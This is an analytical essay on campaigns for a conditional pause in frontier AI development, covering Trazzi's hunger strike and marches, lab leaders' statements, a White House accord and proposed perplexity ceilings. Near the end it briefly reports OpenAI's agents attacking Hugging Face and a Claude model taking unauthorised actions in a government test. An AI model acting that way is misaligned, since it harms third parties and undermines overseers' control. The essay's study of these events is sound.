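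That is a good argument for more time, but it supports a pause at least as well as slower development, because researchers can study the models they already have without training better ones. Amodei could reply that the next generation will go wrong in new ways, so researchers need to see it before they can fix it. He ruled out the kind of pause the marchers want, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

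His plan has three steps, which the companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

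Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices and commitments. They would report incidents and examine how the company trained its models as well as the finished products. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* adds that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

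Trazzi had wanted the promise first and the proof later. Amodei instead offered a way to prove compliance without making the promise. Starting with proof has an advantage, because rivals can't rely on a promise they can't check. But evaluators can only check commitments a company has made. If OpenAI stopped training and Anthropic didn't, METR's staff in Anthropic's offices could truthfully report that Anthropic was keeping all its commitments.

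### How Altman and Musk replied

Altman replied within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access.

Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* reports that several OpenAI executives had already suggested that leading labs should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to build confidence in their safety measures. Six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns until the labs had a shared set of safety standards.

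The exchange gives Trazzi's theory modest support. He had hoped that one lab chief would make a public commitment and that the others would follow, and Altman followed Amodei on embedded evaluators the same day. But hosting a few outside evaluators is a tiny sacrifice for a lab compared with going a year without new models, so Altman might well follow Amodei on evaluators but not on a pause.

Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he backed the argument without proposing any policy, and that neither he nor Altman had fully endorsed the plan. Musk later added that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

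Musk's addition resembles the weakest version of Trazzi's demand, the one about releases, but doesn't mention what rivals would do. Labs could still use their unreleased models to build better ones, the process Amodei had just described as his first concern. So although Musk said Amodei was right, he apparently didn't expect anyone to improve AI more slowly, which was the main thing Amodei wanted.

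Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so he once supported more than any of the other three chiefs did. His company has since raised $20 billion in one funding round, partly to speed up its AI development. He also benefits from Anthropic's growth, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. This makes his agreement with Amodei slightly less surprising, but it would also give him a reason to oppose a real pause, because Anthropic would then need less of his computing power.

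The marchers had asked whether Altman and Musk would stop if every other major lab did, but neither man answered that in his reply to Amodei. A chief executive can favour slower progress but refuse to stop, or be willing to stop but think a gradual slowdown is useless.

### Whether Amodei was selling shares

Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering before the essay appeared, and many people noticed the timing. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that reactions ranged from seeing the essay as a marketing ploy to believing that the world must stop the technology entirely. He decided to take Amodei at his word.

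In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

The timing doesn't prove much. A warning about catastrophe advertises how powerful the product is, but it also gives investors a reason to stay away and regulators a reason to intervene. Anthropic's behaviour after the offering is better evidence. Its shares began trading in November, and at the end of that month Amodei announced a delay to its next model and published a second essay asking for stricter laws. If he had only wanted to sell shares, he could have dropped the subject by then.

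Altman told Fortune on the day of Amodei's essay that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given the concerns about safety. He was probably not giving up much, since his chief financial officer had told employees the month before that a listing could come as early as 2027, and the company may not have been about to list anyway.

Karpf's more serious point is that the head of the leading company benefits when everyone slows down together, which is true even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give the labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage may be a sensible way to get competitors to agree, but it is also a good reason to have someone else set the pace.

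The governments whose help Amodei wanted were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

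Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. This is useful progress on verification if the companies follow through. But an auditor can certify that a lab has excellent internal controls while the lab trains models as fast as it can, and these provisions would not require a lab to stop if its rivals did.

The joint signing is more encouraging than the document's content. An assurance contract requires rival labs to sign the same text, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did so on one day, along with Meta and the main supplier of their chips. This was less than three weeks after Amodei asked for coordination. However, the president was presiding, and the document committed them to little. No Chinese company signed, so even a much stricter accord with the same signatories would have left the problem of China unsolved.

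### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

OpenAI kept looking for a form of slowdown it could support. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit "to not crossing" until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* quotes Altman calling the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

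Pachocki would set the ceiling partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. OpenAI usually uses the logarithm of perplexity. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5.

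Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear when models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they would be. He extrapolated that range and did not propose it as the ceiling. He named no initial limit or starting date.

Perplexity alone would be an awkward basis for a rule. Each lab tests its models on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. A lab can also make a model much more capable with further training after the main run, without changing the perplexity it measured for that run. Pachocki therefore wants a combination of measures, along with common standards for testing.

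Under a ceiling, each lab stops when its own model reaches the limit, so unlike under the marchers' pledge, no lab has to wait for a rival to stop. Smaller labs might find this fairer, because the leader reaches the limit first and the others can then catch up, whereas a pause preserves the leader's advantage. But labs can keep racing until they reach the limit, and if it is too high, one may build a dangerous model before reaching it.

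Pachocki also had a better answer than Trazzi to how long a pause should last. Labs would resume once they had met the milestone, for example by finding a replacement for current systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Someone would still have to judge whether they had met it. As Exame notes, Pachocki's essay didn't announce an agreement between companies or a rule in force. Altman had endorsed the idea of common limits but hadn't committed OpenAI to any.

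### Amodei's second essay

In his November sequel, Amodei moved further towards legislation. He proposed a frontier AI law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A law would bind every American lab at once, so none would have to trust another's word. But it would need the support of a president who opposed broad restrictions, although the Democrats had just won control of Congress.

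The speed limit would be the waiting period of 60 to 90 days described earlier, of which Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if it takes six more generations of Claude before people lose control of AI, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

The same calculation for the longer wait gives 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The wait he recommends for everyone would just about provide that time, but the shorter one he has adopted would fall far short. These figures are rough because Häggström's six generations are a guess, and the real delay would be shorter if researchers made progress with older models during each wait.

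Like Reichstadter, Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. He accuses Amodei of refusing the longer wait unless OpenAI and others guarantee that they will wait too. If that is right, Amodei already has a conditional commitment in mind and could publicly promise that Anthropic will wait 90 days if its main rivals do. This would be much less than the marchers wanted, but rivals could accept it with little fear of falling behind.

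Anthropic may be nearing the point where its existing conditional promises take effect. METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is close to the doubled speed in the second test for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy, though METR may not have measured exactly the same thing.

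Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. These reasons fit poorly with the June forecast. If every serious rival, including those in China, had verifiably stopped, the first reason would no longer apply, but the other two would still be reasons to continue. A company that accepted them might well choose to "slow down" without pausing.

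Amodei may already be less worried about China. In January he said that America's adversaries were moving at a similar pace. Mowshowitz reports that by the second essay Amodei thought the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and had other ways to restrain China. That removes much of the reason he gave at Davos for being unable to slow down.

Amodei made one statement that does not depend on what rivals do. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", which is stronger wording than anything in the June sentence. But Anthropic would have to reach that belief itself, and Karnofsky expects labs to spend years unable to show either that their models are safe or that they are dangerous. In that position, a company could keep believing that safe AI was possible and continue training.

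### How close the statements come to the pledge

The table scores the closest of these statements, and Hassabis's answer at Davos, against five elements of a complete pledge. It includes the marchers' July wording for comparison, because that was also incomplete.

| Statement | Stops frontier development | Triggered by rivals' pause | Identifies the labs | Sets a standard of proof | Sets a duration |
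|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers' demand, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly: "every other major lab in the world" | Partly: "credibly" | No |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Partly: he would advocate a pause | Partly: he also wants worldwide agreement | Partly: every company, in any country | No | No |
| Amodei, January 2026 | No: a slower pace | No: depends on ending chip sales to China | Partly: only Anthropic and DeepMind | No | No |
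| Anthropic Institute, June 2026 | Partly: "slow down or temporarily pause" | Yes | Partly: rivals at the frontier | Partly: "verifiably" | No |
| Musk, September 2026 | No: companies could withhold new capabilities | No | No | No | No |
| Altman, endorsing Pachocki, November 2026 | Partly: no development past a ceiling | No: depends on each lab's own model | Partly: "developers" | Partly: perplexity and other measures | Partly: until labs can monitor AI well enough |

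Anthropic's June sentence differs from the July demand in only one column. Amodei could have given the marchers what they wanted by repeating the sentence in his own name, changing "we expect" to "we will" and removing "slow down or".

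## Whether a conditional promise was the right thing to demand

Some of the best criticism of Trazzi's demand came from people who shared his fears. In early September 2025, Trazzi, who was still fasting, argued about it on LessWrong with Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns on the dangers of AI. Samin respected the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started the strike.

### Samin's case against the strike

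Samin thought a hunger strike could work if it had a just demand, a wise strategy, enough supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain. He didn't think these strikes met that standard. In his view, a few outsiders refusing food wouldn't make an AI company change its plans or help the public understand why AI was dangerous.

Trazzi replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter. He wrote that he hadn't portrayed Hassabis as a villain and was asking for a statement consistent with what Hassabis had already said about AI safety. He thought DeepMind might agree to it.

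Samin answered that a hunger strike was a poor tactic for anyone who didn't want to make the other side look like villains. That was a good point, because a hunger strike puts pressure on its target through the blame the public will place on them if the striker comes to harm. Trazzi was asking fairly politely for something modest, so Hassabis could ignore him without seeming especially cruel.

Someone who had spoken to Trazzi before the fast made a similar objection, that DeepMind could ignore him if he wasn't willing to die, and that if he was, he would waste a life he could put to better use. By this person's account, Trazzi mainly hoped that others would follow his example. Sheremet did, so the plan worked to that extent. But neither man was threatening to starve to death, and the strike makes more sense as a way to get attention than to force Hassabis to act.

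Samin also objected to Trazzi's demand itself. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to halt unless the US government told them to. If they didn't, DeepMind's promise would never take effect and would be useful only as a statement of its position. He suggested asking DeepMind to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China stopped its own companies.

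### Whether a promise can be both cheap and useful

Another participant in the discussion thought that Samin had just explained why the demand was clever. Since the other companies wouldn't agree, DeepMind could make the promise while giving up almost nothing, and might even improve its reputation. Pause campaigners would get a major publicity win. Samin replied that the promise still wouldn't stop anyone.

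Let p be the chance that all DeepMind's rivals stop, C the loss to DeepMind from a pause, and B the benefit to the world of DeepMind joining it. The promise has an expected loss to DeepMind of p × C and an expected direct benefit to the world of p × B. If p is 1%, the expected loss and benefit are each a hundredth of what an actual pause would bring. A promise that is easy to make because it will probably never take effect is nearly useless for the same reason, so Samin was right about its direct effect.

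But the promise could have effects that don't depend on p. Journalists and his own staff could quote it back to Hassabis whenever he said that competition left him no choice. The other labs would also have one less excuse for refusing a joint pause.

The promise might also raise p, the chance of a joint pause. If p rose from 1% to 3%, a pause would still be very unlikely, but anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone should consider the increase enough to justify a one-sentence promise from Hassabis.

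Signing would then become riskier as more labs signed. Suppose there are six labs, and their pledges take effect once all six have signed. The first chief executive to sign takes on very little risk, because five others would have to follow. The sixth would commit his company to stopping that day. So the first lab's promise can carry little risk and still be useful later, but campaigners shouldn't assume that the last signature will be as easy to get.

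The promise also seems to have some downside for lab chiefs, since none of them made it in more than a year of being asked. Their lawyers may have advised against it because of competition law, or they may fear that giving in to one hunger striker would encourage others. They may also not want to pause even if their rivals do. An outsider can't tell which of these reasons applies, but the question at least forces a chief executive who blames his rivals to consider whether they are his only reason for continuing.

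Some of the strike's defenders hoped for a faster effect, arguing that if one lab chief responded, those who stayed silent would look villainous by comparison. Samin doubted this and offered to bet on it. He conceded that an answer from Hassabis might prompt a journalist to put the question to Amodei, who could then no longer act as if he hadn't heard it. When Hassabis later gave a partial answer at Davos, there was little sign that it harmed the other chief executives' reputations, so Samin would probably have won the bet.

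### The promise as an excuse to continue

A more serious worry is that a conditional promise makes the race look respectable. If Hassabis had promised to stop when all the other labs did, and then trained the next Gemini while they continued, he would have done everything Trazzi asked, and the protesters would have had no grounds for complaint by their own standard.

Reichstadter's demand gave Amodei no such cover. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, he explained that he couldn't live with himself unless he did everything he could to ensure there was "a world for my children". He took the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, as a model. By his count, the authorities arrested 5,000 schoolchildren during the campaign, and he believed that this changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. On this theory, protesters succeed by showing the public that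 something is wrong, and a demand with a condition attached would weaken the message. (The comparison helps Trazzi a little too, because the Birmingham campaign ended in an agreement that the city's leading businessmen made together.)

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the same complaint more bluntly in July 2026. When more than a thousand AI employees asked Washington for the means to slow AI down, he wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web. This is fair to Amodei, who signed the petition and could at least have proposed a halt to his board, but less fair to most of the signatories, who could stop only their own work.

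The usual objection to asking one lab to stop alone is that this only changes which lab leads. The delay it produces depends on how far behind the next lab is. Suppose three labs are 24, 27 and 30 months from building a dangerous system. If only the first stops for good, the system is delayed by three months, and if only the third stops, it isn't delayed at all. If all three stop for two years, it is delayed by two years.

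This example is slightly unfair to Reichstadter. Labs learn from one another's models, so the second lab might slow down without a leader to copy. The leading company would also give the public a very strong warning by closing its most profitable business because of the danger. But a few months' delay and a warning would still achieve much less than a joint pause, and the company would give up its influence over whatever happened next.

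In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026), who favours pausing as soon as possible, describes why a developer finds this choice so hard. The company might kill everyone if it continues, but if it pauses it will certainly lose money, and another developer may kill everyone anyway. Dickens doubts that anyone could assess the risk rationally under that much pressure. His doubt applies just as much to a lab chief who has decided that he must keep racing to make AI safer.

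Reichstadter could reject this calculation. He claimed that the labs had no right to risk other people's lives, and a person can have a duty not to do something even if someone else will do it instead. A lab could only answer that its presence makes the outcome safer, but outsiders have no good way to check whether the benefits of its safety research outweigh the harm from its new models.

As a criticism of Trazzi's demand, though, the "excuse" objection overlooks that the labs already had the excuse. Anthropic used it in February 2026 to justify dropping its promise of a unilateral pause. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) presents his first march, a month later, as coming after that decision. A conditional promise would have turned a general complaint about competitors into a claim about what Anthropic would do if they paused too, which people could hold it to.

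The condition also helps in debate outside the labs. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained in *Open Thread 427* that public debate about pausing AI had mostly stalled on the false claim that a pause must be unilateral. He accepted that there were good objections to a pause, but thought people rarely reached them. Trazzi's wording addresses the false claim in its first sentence, whereas people can still reply to Reichstadter's demand that the other labs would carry on.

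### Asking governments instead

PauseAI also wants everyone to stop together, but it makes that demand of governments. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a conference for pause campaigners, describes a programme that included sign-making, a protest and training in how to lobby elected representatives. Local organisers said they followed up repeatedly with their representatives. The attendee left with a more favourable view of PauseAI's approach.

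There is a good case for lobbying politicians first. Unlike Altman, members of Congress need votes. A law can also stop a lab whose chief executive refuses to promise anything, and companies that obey it don't have to fear being prosecuted as a cartel. A treaty could bind Chinese companies, which an American lab's promise can't do.

The disadvantage is how long an international agreement could take. One commenter on a post about pausing listed the likely stages: winning over the public and policymakers, working out details such as how to track chips, negotiating, negotiating again after the first attempt fails, and finally agreeing to begin two years later. The commenter thought campaigners were several years into the first two stages, with a long way to go.

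The Internet Governance Project, a research group, is pessimistic about the whole idea in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), its response to the Anthropic Institute's June essay. The group drew on its own attempt to set up a neutral international body that would identify who was behind cyberattacks. It learned that "knowing what needs to be done is not the obstacle" and that the hard part was getting rival states to commit. It also warned that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

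That lesson counts against PauseAI's treaty more than against a promise among a handful of American companies. But Trazzi included the Chinese labs in his condition, and Beijing could presumably order them to continue, so his version has the same problem. How serious the warning about surveillance is depends on how strict the pause is. Most people would tolerate inspections of a few hundred large data centres, but they might not tolerate searches for every small cluster of chips.

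Samin's own suggestion, that labs should ask the government to act, has had poor results so far. By mid-September 2026 both Amodei and Altman had called for government help with pacing AI. Trazzi wrote on 15 September that Washington had "yet to answer their calls". Two weeks later, the government produced a voluntary accord that didn't require anyone to slow down. So a lab chief's appeal to the government can be as easy to make as a promise to his rivals, and just as ineffective. It is early to judge, though, because laws usually take longer than a few weeks.

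The two demands can also support each other. If Altman had promised to stop when every other major lab did, OpenAI's lobbyists would find it awkward to oppose a law that stopped all the labs on the same day. Legislators would also know that the companies had accepted the principle. This is probably the best answer to Samin, because the promise would be useful even if he was right that only a government could bring about a pause.

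### Sloan and Grace on whether to pause now

Robin Sloan, a novelist who joined the July 2026 march, liked the demand partly for its "simplicity and clarity". He also wrote that even the keenest supporters of faster AI agree that the technology is powerful, that nobody really understands how it works, and that its effects on the economy and human psychology are very hard to plan for. He thought this called for deliberation by countries over years, instead of by companies over weeks.

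Sloan wanted people to prove that they could make choices about a powerful technology, even if the danger was smaller than the gloomiest campaigners feared. If they couldn't, he wrote, "a machine god has already taken over this planet, and it's called the market". He wasn't trying to outlaw language models. He borrowed a point that Anthropic's Jack Clark often makes, that if all development stopped, businesses and researchers could still spend decades working out how to use the existing models.

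Five weeks earlier, Sloan (2026), in *The architecture of a pause*, had welcomed the Anthropic Institute's statement that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did, calling it a small but very meaningful step. He then marched to ask for a full promise. At least for Sloan, a partial promise from a lab didn't remove the reason to protest, which is some evidence against the fear that weak statements will make campaigners stop protesting.

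Shortly before the July march, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, posted *AI pause the case for ASAP*, which addresses people who favour a pause but not yet. She lists their reasons for waiting. They think a later pause would give safety researchers better AI to work with. They also think the world may tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, which shouldn't be used up early, and that the public may turn against AI safety if a pause proves unnecessary. Finally, they think current models aren't dangerous.

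Grace finds all of this questionable. Nobody can stop the whole industry at the exact moment they choose, so it would keep getting more dangerous while they tried. A first pause would make a second one easier, because the machinery would exist and people would know that a pause was possible. The public might become more active if it saw that institutions could control technology. If people wait until they are sure that models are dangerous, they will start far too late.

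Dickens adds that the temptation to continue will grow. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people will be worth enormous sums, and companies will lobby hard to keep developing it. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up work on making AI more capable, perhaps more so, because progress in capability is easier to measure. If one person with a good model can eventually do work that used to need a team, secret research will be harder to detect. Dickens allows that mass unemployment could make the public much more willing to stop AI, and he hopes it will, but he doesn't want to rely on it.

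The weakest part of Grace's case is the claim that an early pause would be useful practice for a later one. One commenter pointed out that Covid gave the world practice at fighting a pandemic but left many people hostile to the measures. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would barely notice a pause in AI research. That is a reasonable answer, though investors would notice. A third thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one, particularly if China caught up in the meantime.

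The marchers seldom discussed how Grace's argument bears on the pledge. Trazzi's promise has no date, so it would take effect whenever the other labs stopped, even if that was two years earlier than a chief executive thought best. A chief executive who sincerely wanted to save the pause for the last moment would have an honest reason to refuse, though not a very good one if Grace is right that the last moment is impossible to pick.

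Other critics think that any pause would do harm. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, that left its pro-pause author warier of the idea. Antra expects that politics would make a pause almost impossible to end, and that the threat of regulation would scatter research onto hidden hardware. Antra also fears that treating AI systems as enemies would make them harder to align. The first objection is stronger against a treaty than against a voluntary pledge, which any lab could leave, though this also makes the pledge easier to break.

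### How Trazzi's theory changed

Trazzi's plan in September 2025 was to persuade Hassabis first. He had also thought about which other companies protesters could influence. He defended Reichstadter's choice of Anthropic over OpenAI, arguing that many Anthropic employees cared about safety and would debate the strike internally. He also said that Amodei, who had warned publicly about AI's dangers, would look inconsistent if he was responsible for any action against the strike. Trazzi thought Reichstadter had a much better chance of getting a meeting at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

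By the summer of 2026, public attention had become much more important to his plan. In a comment on Grace's post, Trazzi listed four ways in which protests could bring about a pause:

- They build a coalition with groups that are already active on other issues. The July march had six partner organisations when he wrote, including the National Union of Healthcare Workers, and 13 groups by 7 July.
- They get press coverage, which makes AI a more important political issue. He cited reports on the March protest in the New York Times, the Washington Post and The Atlantic.
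- They push labs into making more conditional statements about pausing.
- They put a pause at the centre of public debate, so that chief executives can't avoid the question.

Only the third still depends directly on the labs. The other three could succeed even if every chief executive refused, because refusals also make news. The campaign is therefore much harder to defeat, but it is also harder to tell when it has failed. If both an answer from Amodei and his silence count as progress, the promise has become mostly a way to talk about a pause.

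The broader coalition also had a drawback. Ronak Mehta's *You should come to the AI protest*, written to persuade AI researchers to join, warned them that some marchers would care mainly about data centres' water use and others would shout at lab employees to quit. Mehta saw this as a normal part of building a coalition. Still, the more causes a march includes, the easier it is for a chief executive to miss, or pretend to miss, the one promise the organisers want from him.

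In September, Trazzi asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. There is no sign that they did. The demand was strange coming from the inventor of the conditional pledge, because it didn't depend on rival labs also pausing. An order from the city could have disrupted OpenAI and Anthropic while Google DeepMind carried on in London. The two companies could also have moved staff elsewhere, and they don't train their largest models in downtown offices.

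About two dozen people came to that march, compared with hundreds in July. The timing explains much of the difference, because Trazzi announced the September march two days in advance and held it on a Thursday morning. Sloan's account gives some support to the idea that July's clear, conditional demand helped draw the bigger crowd.

### What changed the lab chiefs' tone

The order of events rules out some explanations for the chief executives' growing interest in slowing down.

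| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes in San Francisco and London |
| January 2026 | Hassabis says he thinks he would advocate a pause if all his rivals were willing |
| March 2026 | First San Francisco march |
| June 2026 | The Anthropic Institute expects that Anthropic would slow or pause if others verifiably did |
| July 2026 | Second march; news of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face; AI employees' petition |
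| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some training |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agree; third march |

Trazzi claims some credit for the January and June statements. He wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed that he would pause if everyone else also paused". That overstates Hassabis's answer, which was "I think so" and concerned what he would advocate. Trazzi was more careful in a later comment on Grace's post, where he called it a statement "or at least a comment / answer". He also attributed Emily Chang's question to the hunger strike, but his only public evidence is that her question was much the same as his.

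Trazzi points out that Anthropic's June sentence came after the March protest, but about eleven weeks passed between them, and a great deal else happened in that time. He makes a stronger claim about OpenAI, which had written that coordination, including slowing frontier development, would become more important. He says he has reasons, which he must keep private for now, to believe that the protest was "instrumental" in OpenAI writing this.

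The Hugging Face attack can't explain the January and June statements, because it hadn't happened yet. The June essay may have been prompted by its own subject, AI's growing ability to speed up AI research. Money is another possible cause. According to an analysis from Fudan University, observers connected Anthropic's call for a slowdown with its preparations to sell shares because the two came so close together. Neither explanation rules out some influence from the marches.

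The security incidents explain what happened after July much better than the protests do. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* treats the Hugging Face attack as the event that ended researchers' optimism. Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", and said the labs might have to pace AI development while society adapted. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training after two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic stopped any training because of a march.

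Research on other protests doesn't settle the matter. Mehta lists several books for doubters, including one by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that found nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. That is a good reason to keep protests peaceful, but it doesn't measure whether a peaceful march works better than no march. Two other books on the list should make organisers more cautious. One, edited by Marco Giugni, discusses how hard it is to show that a movement caused the results people credit to it. In the other, Zeynep Tufekci argues that the internet lets people assemble huge crowds without building an organisation that can do much afterwards.

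Protests and incidents may also work together. Germany had had a large anti-nuclear movement for decades before the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Within months of the disaster, its government shut eight reactors and set a date for closing the rest. The movement had already made closing reactors a familiar idea when politicians wanted to act. Trazzi's marches could have done something similar for the idea of a joint pause before July, on a much smaller scale.

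Samin said in 2025 that he would somewhat change his mind if coverage of the strikes spread widely in the United States with a good message, and Trazzi offered to revisit the argument at the end of the year. In January 2026, Trazzi offered his documentary as the best answer he could give. It came out twelve days before Hassabis spoke at Davos, so it couldn't include what Trazzi now considers the strike's main success. Trazzi is still keeping the best evidence of his influence on OpenAI private, and nobody else can judge how much credit he deserves until he can publish it.
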